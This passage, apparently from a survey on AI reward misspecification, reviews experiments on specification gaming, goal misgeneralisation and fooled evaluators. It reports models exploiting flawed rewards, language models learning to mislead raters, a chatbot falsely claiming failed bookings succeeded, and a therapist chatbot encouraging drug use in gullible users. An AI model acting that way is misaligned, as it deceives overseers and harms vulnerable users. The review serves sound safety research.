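|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Not required | Yes | No, actions can count |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Yes, eventually | Yes for the harm, no for the remedy | Yes |
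| Fluri and colleagues | Yes, with or without a penalty | Yes | No, actions can count |
| Marklund and colleagues | Yes for the harm, with a penalty for the remedy | Yes | Yes |

Real training doesn't find the exact best policy for its reward. Developers often stop training early or use a KL penalty, and both usually prevent the most extreme results. But harm doesn't require exact optimisation. In Gans's example, quality had fallen well below its starting value at $\beta = 0.005$, when the model was still giving the best answer 31% of the time. Better algorithms and more computing power also bring training closer to the assumption of exact optimisation.

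Assuming a fixed proxy is reasonable for a single training run in which developers train a reward model and then optimise a policy against it. The assumption is less accurate over a product's lifetime, because designers revise the reward when they see bad behaviour. Theorems that rely on it therefore apply best to faults that nobody notices between revisions.

The assumption that reward depends only on outcomes suits some training methods better than others. A coding agent that earns reward when its finished program passes a set of tests fits it closely. Training a model to imitate human text doesn't fit, because the score depends on whether each step matches what a person wrote. Human ratings of a chatbot's replies fall in between, since raters judge the reply itself and seldom see what happens after someone acts on it.

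Marklund and colleagues state that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial development produces. That may be true of the objectives, but developers often freeze a model's weights before release, and a frozen model is no longer explicitly optimising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might still act as if it were pursuing an outcome.

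## Controlled experiments with reinforcement learning agents

Theorems describe what can happen under stated assumptions, and experiments can test whether ordinary training behaves the same way. In a controlled experiment, researchers build the environment, so they can measure the intended objective even when the agent's reward omits part of it. They can also change one factor, such as the size of the network or the position of an object, while keeping everything else the same. Small simulated environments are therefore useful for finding out what causes a failure. They give little indication of how often such failures happen in large systems, because researchers usually choose environments where they expect to see them.

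Some of these experiments train agents on a reward the researchers know is wrong, and others on a reward they know is right. The resulting behaviour can look similar. For example, a car that stops on a slip road and a game character that jumps on the spot beside a wall both seem stuck, but the car is earning a high reward while the character earns nothing.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do worse on the intended objective when their reward is flawed. They used four simulators:

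- Traffic: the agent controls a few cars among human-like drivers on a motorway, where a slip road joins or the lanes narrow.
- Covid: the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of social-distancing rules in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas.
- Glucose: every five minutes, the agent decides how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- Riverraid: the agent flies a plane over a river in an Atari game.

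Pan and colleagues wrote a true reward for each task and a total of nine proxy rewards across the tasks. Some proxies include the right terms but weight them wrongly, for example by penalising lane changes too little. Others measure the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of average journey time. One measures speed over too small an area, only near the junction. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. To vary capability, they mainly changed the number of weights in the network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

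| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| Covid | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
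| Covid | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. With average speed as the reward, agents with small networks joined the motorway and slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and never joined.

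Stopping is rewarded because it can raise the average speed. Suppose that 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, all 21 cars travel at 27 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second, and the average across all 21 rises to 28.6. However, stopping can also make the average journey longer. On a 900-metre stretch, every journey takes 33 seconds if the car joins. If it stops and takes ten minutes to complete its journey, the average rises to 57 seconds. The two measures differ because one stationary car can lower the average speed only slightly, but its journey time has no upper limit.

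Pan and colleagues call these abrupt changes phase transitions and worry that they come with little warning. An engineer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars joining the motorway normally.

They varied capability in three other ways. In the traffic simulator, finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward. In the Covid simulator, more testing for infections gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalues smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, the same rise and fall as in Gans's example. Larger networks had not lowered the true reward with that proxy, so the count of five in nine depends on which kind of capability the researchers vary.

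A designer who relied on checking whether the proxy and the true reward were correlated could easily have missed these faults. Across repeated runs of the same agent, the correlation was positive in most cases, including some where the true reward fell as agents became more capable. Of the examples tested, it was negative only for average speed on the motorway.

Two of the five declines in true reward are less worrying than they sound. In the Covid simulator, the larger networks brought in restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They scored worse because the true reward also counts the political cost of imposing rules before the public sees many infections. In the glucose simulator, the larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but scored worse because they used more insulin, and the true reward measures the cost of treatment.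 At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit offsets the cost of about 4,200 extra units. Many patients would choose the safer treatment even if it cost more. The traffic results are better evidence of harm, because no driver wants to be left waiting on a slip road indefinitely.

In four cases the true reward did not fall as networks grew. In Riverraid with the shooting penalty, agents with larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and collected more points. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. These four cases show that an agent can become much more capable without an overall decline in true reward. They don't contradict the prediction that enough optimisation pressure makes a flawed proxy harmful, because a decline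 might begin in networks larger than those tested.

Pan and colleagues also tried to automate oversight. They tested three programs for detecting bad policies by how differently they acted from a trusted policy with acceptable results. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best result was 89%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. Acting differently from a trusted policy is an uncertain warning sign because a policy may also act differently by being better.

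### Gridworlds with a hidden score

In the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues built in 2017, the observed reward can differ from a hidden performance score. In one environment, a box blocks the way to the goal, and pushing it into a corner is irreversible. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that pushing the box straight down earns 45 observed points but only 35 hidden ones, while a detour that leaves the box movable earns 43 of each. An agent that learns only from the observed reward gains two observed points by taking the direct route but loses eight hidden ones.

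Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text so that language models could play them. At each step, the model sees a grid of characters, gives its reasoning and chooses a direction. The prompt identifies the model's own symbol and the four possible moves, but gives no goal, reward or safety rule. Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models from 2025 without training them on the task. These are some of the average scores:

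| Environment | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut across a tile that deducts points only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward includes the penalty either way. In Tomato Watering, the agent should water plants but can use a bucket that makes them all appear watered. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps but can earn reward by stepping on and off a single arrow tile.

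Çağatan and Zhao conclude that specification gaming appears without any training on the task. The evidence for this is weaker than the gaps between the scores suggest. In Absent Supervisor, the models crossed the tile whether or not the supervisor was present, even though crossing under supervision lost them points. Nobody had told them what the tile did, so they may have just taken the shortest route. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth on one tile, but earned less observed reward than Qwen3-235B-Thinking did by completing laps. Under Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' definition, gaming has to score highly with the evaluator, so this is poor performance.

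A good hidden score can be just as misleading. In an environment with an off switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the hidden reward, close to the maximum, because it did not resist interruption. Its written reasoning shows that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

The missing instructions also matter. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They stress that this was still well below the 48.4 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without the instruction. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

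Their training experiments are stronger evidence because the observed reward shaped the models' behaviour. They used four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. Before this training, all four scored near the bottom of the scale in the environments used, with no comparable gap between observed and hidden scores. Reinforcement learning on the observed reward then produced such a gap. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-weight model reached about 40 observed points and 25 hidden ones, and two of three runs of the 7-billion-weight model reached about 25 observed points and 10 hidden ones. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-weight models learned to step back and forth on one tile, which earned about 22 observed points and almost no hidden ones.

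A larger model therefore did not remove the gaming, though Çağatan and Zhao had to stop the 14-billion-parameter runs in these two environments before training had fully settled. But training on the flawed reward did more good than their summary suggests. In Absent Supervisor, it taught the 14-billion-parameter model to game but also made it much better at the intended task, raising its hidden reward from −62.5 to about 25.

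### Whether failed exploration explains the gaming

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gaming to a failure of exploration caused by the model's early competence. A conventional agent's early moves are random and take it down many routes, whereas a language model can already read the grid and heads for the nearest apparent reward. The training method, GRPO, runs the model four times from the same starting point and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all four attempts take the shortcut, there is no safe attempt to reinforce.

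They tried several ways to make the models explore:

- Scoring individual steps instead of whole attempts made no difference.
- A prompt that encouraged the model to visit unexplored areas delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help.
- A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the gaming, and a bonus ten times as large made the model incoherent.

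These results fit the diagnosis, but they also fit a simpler explanation: the reward is wrong. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe route. A model that tried both would learn to prefer the shortcut, so more exploration could not help. In Boat Race, stepping back and forth earned about 22 points and the model that completed laps earned about 24, so even a perfect search would gain little reward by choosing laps.

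Failed exploration is a better explanation where the observed and hidden rewards are identical. In Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, and it loses a point with every step. The smaller models mistook water for the goal. Walking into it ended the attempt early, which lost fewer points than wandering, so training reinforced it. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model found the real goal and scored about 45, near the maximum. Training would have reinforced this better policy, but most runs never found it.

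### A coin in the wrong place

An agent trained with a correct reward can also succeed in training and fail later. The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any, so the reward matches what the researchers want.

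The researchers trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. They then put the coin in a random reachable place and left the reward unchanged. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

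Counting collected coins overstates how well an agent has learned to seek them, because an agent running to the right hits some by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and lava, which could account for the difference of 3.63 percentage points.

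Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline implies, so the coin may have had some influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm and found that making the coin invisible barely changed the score. All three teams agree that the coin's position had little or no effect on where the agent went.

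The goal the agent had learned is harder to establish, because "go right" and "go to the wall" both fit its behaviour. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time, so the part of the network that chooses actions had learned to go right. The critic, a part that estimates how much reward each situation will lead to, gave its highest estimates beside the wall. A visible coin did not significantly change these estimates. Although both parts were trained on the same correct reward, they had learned different wrong goals.

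Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. The reward and the game stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the coin's fixed position had caused the problem. Shah and colleagues found that training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

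### How much variety is enough

The two per cent figure does not hold for every task. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the mouse continued to rely on location until that region was quite large.

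*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports similar tests from 2025 in three new environments. The researchers varied the share of training levels in which the true goal and a rival goal required different behaviour. In a maze with cheese in the corner, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until this share reached about 10%. In a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish, a share of about 1% was enough for the agent to learn to seek the cheese instead of the dish.

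Part of the reason is that training seldom finds the exact best policy. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and 2% of levels have cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.02 in average reward. If training stops within 0.05 of the best possible average reward, such a mouse can count as fully trained. The researchers prove that this can happen whenever the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the allowed shortfall. The proof doesn't show that it will happen, since the intended goal may be easier for the algorithm to learn.

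The experiments also tested training methods that select levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. These methods usually gave the agent more of the rare informative levels. In the corner maze, all of them produced the right goal when only 1% of the original levels were informative. This supports the view that the failure comes from a shortage of such levels. The methods still depend on informative levels appearing and on the reward being right in them.

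### Keys that are no longer useful

In CoinRun, the agent learned to go to a place that happened to coincide with the goal. Langosco and colleagues produced a different confusion in a maze with keys and chests. The agent picks up keys, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth collecting.

The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. It had learned to pursue keys as a goal, although they were only useful for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came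 across them more often than it earned rewards.

The reward function also stayed the same throughout, but the failure is milder than in CoinRun. An agent that collects every key may still open every chest eventually, so its total reward can fall less than its behaviour suggests.

### A partner who goes the wrong way

Shah and colleagues describe a more harmful case, from an earlier DeepMind project on learning by imitation that was not designed to test goal misgeneralisation. An agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit five coloured spheres in an order that changes each time. It gains points for each correct sphere and loses points for each wrong one. During training, an expert partner often visits the spheres in the right order, so following the partner is the quickest way to learn the order. The agent earns no points for following the partner.

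Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and lost more and more points, doing much worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent could see the points it was losing, so it had the information it needed to stop. But its partner in training had always been right, so it had never had a reason to learn to abandon a partner when it lost points.

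When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the edge of the map. Following the anti-expert did far more damage because the agent could still navigate well.

The agent's own success can also cause the distribution shift. In a gridworld that Shah and colleagues built, agents collect apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. One agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have collected apples. Agents trained on 100-step games switched to apples, because they had experienced a world without monsters.

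Another agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase. It earned a point for each tree it chopped down, and new trees grew more often when more were standing. The chance of a new tree at each step was about 29% with nine trees left, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. While the agent was still clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became efficient, it destroyed the forest and went through a long period of almost no reward before it learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where trees could not return after the last one fell, it never recovered. Continued learning therefore corrects a wrong goal only if the agent survives long enough and still has something to learn from.

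Shah and colleagues point out that they deliberately constructed many of their examples, so these are weak evidence of how likely the failure is in practice. In the monster gridworld, they had to make the monsters faster because the agent had learned to run away instead of collecting shields. They also abandoned attempts that did not produce a clear wrong goal. The anti-expert case is better evidence that the failure can arise unplanned, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it does.

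### A formal definition

The anti-expert case shows why a definition has to distinguish a competent agent from a confused one. Shah and colleagues start with a scoring function $s$, which measures how well a model does on a set of situations. Training chooses weights $\theta$ for a model $f_\theta$. Misgeneralisation is possible when two sets of weights do equally well in training but not afterwards:

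$$s(f_{\theta_1}, D_{\text{train}}) \approx s(f_{\theta_2}, D_{\text{train}}), \qquad s(f_{\theta_1}, D_{\text{test}}) > s(f_{\theta_2}, D_{\text{test}})$$

If training happens to choose $\theta_2$, the model does badly in the new setting. This counts as goal misgeneralisation if three conditions hold there:

1. The model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
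3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

A model is capable of a task if quick tuning, such as a new prompt or a little extra training, would make it perform the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs that task well without tuning. The definition does not depend on whether the model has desires or stores a goal in its network. The CoinRun agent meets the conditions because it can cross a level safely, fails to seek the coin and reliably reaches the right-hand end. The agent with the upside-down view does not, because it no longer acts coherently.

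The definition leaves some room for judgement, because it sets no limit on how much tuning counts as quick and because an imaginative observer can invent a goal to fit almost any behaviour. Shah and colleagues reduce the second problem by choosing examples in which the model performs a non-trivial task almost perfectly.

Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test for goal misgeneralisation. They compare how probable a path $\tau$ would be for an agent pursuing some reward, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, and for a device following fixed reactions, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. They classify a failure as goal misgeneralisation if reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. In a small gridworld, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for paths to the wrong place and about 7% for aimless paths. They generated these paths from simple rules, and they acknowledge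 that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Which goal an agent learns

Neither definition predicts which goal an agent will learn when several fit the training data. Langosco and colleagues tested one such case by training an agent to reach a yellow line, then giving it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, so it relied more on colour than on shape.

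In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) carried out a much larger study of this kind. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and others on two targets in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first. Most pairs included nothing the agent had trained on, so its choices could have been erratic.

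They weren't. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing object A over object B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

Under this formula, if an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. When the scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs, the formula correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents had fairly consistent preferences about objects for which they had received no instructions in training.

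Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. Both teams used image-processing networks and learning algorithms from the same family, so the preferred feature seems to depend on details of the objects and mazes. A designer can't assume that an agent will always favour the same one.

An agent trained to find one object and then a different one also tended to keep favouring the first object's features. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent relied on it more and learned less about what was new in the second. This could matter for language models, which developers also train in stages. However, Brown and Young tested only small maze agents, with one random starting point for each training sequence. Their predictive model did almost as well when it ignored the order of the stages, so order had only a modest effect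 overall.

Most of these choices were neither right nor wrong, because the training reward did not rank the new objects. The study therefore measures how goals extend to new situations, not how often those goals are harmful. But its systematic design is closer to what would be needed to estimate that frequency than a collection of selected failures is.

### Telling the two failures apart

Experimenters can tell specification gaming from misgeneralisation by checking whether the reward favours the behaviour in the new situation. When the reward is a program, they can run it to find out. The average-speed formula gives a high score when the car stays on the slip road, so the agent is gaming its specification. In CoinRun, the agent that jumps beside the wall is misgeneralising, because the reward gives nothing for reaching the wall.

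Human judgement can serve as such a test only if someone records it, which was the difficulty in Shah's quiz. Shah and colleagues found a real example in InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned from people's preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery shop without being caught.

The model's harmful advice could be goal misgeneralisation. Perhaps nearly all the training questions were harmless, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm". But during training, the labellers were told to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. If they would have preferred the advice to a polite refusal, the feedback was wrong and the model was gaming it.

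One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that some labellers had preferred such harmful answers and others had rejected them. Running the reward model on the shoplifting advice would show the score that the policy was likely to receive in training, but a high score could reflect either what the labellers wanted or the reward model's mistake about an unfamiliar question. Asking the labellers again would help only if they agreed with one another and still judged by the same instructions.

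## Experiments in which the evaluator is fooled

Human raters, reward models and AI judges all measure the quality of a system's work, so Goodhart's law applies to them as it does to any other measure. Experimenters can detect when these evaluators fail by comparing their verdicts with a better measurement that is not used in training, such as a game's true score or the known answer to a problem.

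An evaluator can miss an error for three reasons. It may lack access to the relevant fact, like the warehouse inspector who had only the scan log. It may have all the facts but be unable to judge them, as most people would be with a long proof. Or it may check too rarely and miss errors that occur between checks. The remedies are, respectively, more information, help with judging and more frequent checks, so it matters which weakness an experiment has produced.

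### A hand in front of the camera

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using people's comparisons of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand in front of the object without touching it, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. Raters approved, the reward model learned from their choices, and training reinforced the pose. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate.

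That repair shows that the raters erred because they could not see the grasp properly. Once they could, they were able to judge it well. The evidence is a single animation with no numerical results, so it does not show how often such tricks arise.

This limitation also affected how the same project handled torque, the twisting force at a robot's joints. The standard versions of its robot tasks penalise large torques, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, removed the penalty because torque can't be seen in a video. High torque would still strain a real robot's motors, but raters who watched only the clips would have no reason to penalise the robot for it.

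### Checks in the wrong places

Raters in these experiments usually took three to five seconds to compare clips one or two seconds long, and their feedback covered less than 1% of what the agents did. To test whether the timing of feedback mattered, Christiano and colleagues ran a version that collected every comparison at the start of training. A program that had access to the true score made the comparisons, so the evaluator could assess everything in each clip.

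The agents sometimes did badly anyway. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys, a case included on Krakovna's list. The early clips showed agents early in training, and the reward model learned from them only part of what determines the score. When comparisons continued throughout training, agents did nearly as well as those trained on the game's real score.

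Even a reward model that keeps receiving fresh comparisons may work only for the agent it was trained alongside. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this by freezing reward models and using them to train new agents from scratch. In one task, which used a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, they kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from one million to eight million steps. Longer training improved the first agents' performance, but new agents trained with the resulting reward models performed worse.

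McKinney and colleagues suggest that because well-trained agents produce mostly good clips, the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with. The effect did not appear in their gridworlds, so it may depend on the task.

One gridworld experiment did show how an evaluator can fail where it has little training data. Agents earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The first agents seldom went outside, and single reward models sometimes gave spuriously high rewards there. Some new agents trained on single models did much better than the first ones, but almost as many scored close to zero. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as its predecessor, because the five rarely made the same mistake. All the preferences came from a formula based on the true reward, so human error played no part.

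### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because measuring how a reward model fails as optimisation increases would take an enormous number of human judgements. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary requests, and the researchers used the results to train and test smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

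They did this in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which is the selection among $n$ answers in Wahi's example. In both cases, they measured the distance from the original policy $\pi_0$ as the square root of the KL divergence:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so drawing 1,000 answers gives a distance of 2.4 and drawing 60,000 gives 3.2. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed these formulas:

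$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ sets how fast the improvement disappears. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, quality peaks at about 150 sampled answers, and the whole gain is lost at about 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times that distance. With both methods, the proxy score keeps rising while quality falls.

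Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain, since it implies an infinitely steep improvement at the start. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended this second formula to methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4 to judge quality. The formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, which has the same shape as the best-of-$n$ curve, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact curve.

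These results confirm, for one kind of evaluator, the prediction that more optimisation eventually makes the outcome worse. They also show that the regressional effect can't be the whole explanation, since the gold score fell.

Larger reward models gave better gold scores. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size, so the benefit came from a smaller $\beta$. Reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all of them improved above that number. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

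Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Pan and colleagues had found that larger networks often exploited a flawed reward more, though Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not improve the score at any given distance, although this may depend on the training settings.

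The gold model is a convenient but imperfect substitute for people. It always ranks the same pair the same way, while people disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements. It also has the same architecture as the proxies and may make the same errors. An answer that both overrated would count as an improvement, so the curves could make optimisation look safer than it is.

### Raters with three minutes

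In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real people. They trained language models with 7 billion weights on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in the training rewards.

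The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task | Training reward | Change in approval | Rater error, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
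|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model built for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model built from general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three. When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness, accuracy improved and the model's wrong outputs misled raters far less often. The deception therefore came from the flawed reward rather than simply from training.

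On the question task, where guessing would produce a 50% error rate, raters did only slightly better than chance before training and in one case did worse than chance afterwards. The time limit must be part of the reason. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Raters had only three minutes, so they had to rely on the evidence the model gave them, and the trained models had become better at selecting or inventing it. More time might have prevented many of the errors.

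The programming task is better evidence that people couldn't judge the work, because raters could run the programs and write their own tests. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine of the ten raters made more errors on them. The trained model's faulty programs often passed every test a rater wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which left raters more dependent on testing. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test suite and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's passed all the rater's tests.

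The programming reward came from tests rather than people. Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot study that raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other. But the result was partly built into the experiment, which trained a model to pass simple tests and then asked people who relied on simple tests to check its work. With only ten raters, the increase in error was barely statistically significant.

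### Users who are easier to influence

A company can also train a chatbot on its users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which are free to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the possible effects of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate the users. Their main chatbot was an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, which had already undergone safety training.

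In one setting, a simulated user asked the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to respond badly when told about the error. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot claimed that bookings had succeeded, or raised doubts about whether the trip was a good idea. The simulated users, like the people who rated the robot hand, approved of an outcome they couldn't see.

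In another setting, the user asks a chatbot therapist about an urge such as taking drugs. Williams and colleagues made a small share of the users "gameable", so that they gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice, because it could earn the highest reward only by treating the two groups differently. The targeting also appeared when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible.

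This kind of behaviour is hard to catch by sampling. If 2% of users are gameable, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language also failed to distinguish the chatbot that had learned to target these users from the original.

The researchers tried using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was worse at recognising. Comparing training with and without the filter gives direct evidence that a fix can replace one failure with another, although here both were forms of specification gaming. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as much as 75% of the training data, had little effect on the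 therapist chatbot's harmful advice but improved scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The simulated users behaved as the researchers instructed, so the study can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice. Paid raters are also harder to target, because a model usually knows nothing about them. The sycophantic 2025 version of GPT-4o is better evidence of what happens with real users.

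### Where people did the judging

Only some of these experiments put a person in the evaluator's place, and those with the cleanest separation of causes mostly did not.

| Experiment | Main weakness of the evaluator | Source of the training feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Could not see depth | People |
| Pong with early feedback only | Looked only at the start | A program that knew the score |
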